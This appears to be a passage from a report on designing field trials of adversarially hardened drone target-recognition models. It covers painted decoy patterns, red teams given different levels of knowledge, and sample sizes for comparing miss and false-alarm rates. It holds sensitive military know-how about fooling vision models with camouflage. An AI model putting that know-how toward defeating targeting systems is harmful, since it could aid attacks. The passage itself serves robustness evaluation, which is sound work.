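A trial of an adversarially trained model needs to also run an ordinary model, with the same design and training images, on the same recordings. The recordings should show the vehicles bare, in an arbitrary pattern such as stripes, and in a pattern computed to fool the model. Without the arbitrary pattern, testers can't tell whether the computed one fools the model any better than arbitrary paint would.

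Testers have to compute a new pattern for each model, including the hardened one, then print it at full size and fit it to a real vehicle. Di and colleagues' trial with a wrapped car shows how much of its effect a pattern can lose between the computer and the vehicle. Testers should also vary how much the attackers know. DARPA plans to give SABER's red team different amounts of information about the systems, according to *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025). A trial of a hardened model could do the same, with teams ranging from one that has only watched the drone fly to one that has the model's weights.

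DARPA's call for proposals lists the conditions that laboratory tests leave out: changing light and weather, glare, movement of both camera and target, the resulting changes in distance and angle, and the processing inside the sensor. A test of target recognition should also include terrain that doesn't appear in the training images, several vehicles of each type, and engines both running and cold. If the drone carries both a thermal and an ordinary camera, the attackers have to account for both.

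The trial also has to be large enough to show a difference between the models. If the ordinary model misses 30% of painted vehicles and the hardened one misses 20%, an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level takes about 290 separate passes per model. Successive frames from one pass don't count as separate. Comparing false-alarm rates takes even more data. Telling a rate of 1% from one of 3%, as in the earlier example of 10,000 vehicles, takes about 760 civilian vehicles per model, and the developers have to fix the alert threshold before they see any of them. Civilian traffic is cheap to film, so repainting and flying will probably take most of the budget.

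After the first round, the developers should retrain the model on the data they recorded. The attackers should then get the new model and more film or paint. The trial should measure how many days each side needed and how many vehicles the model missed in the meantime.
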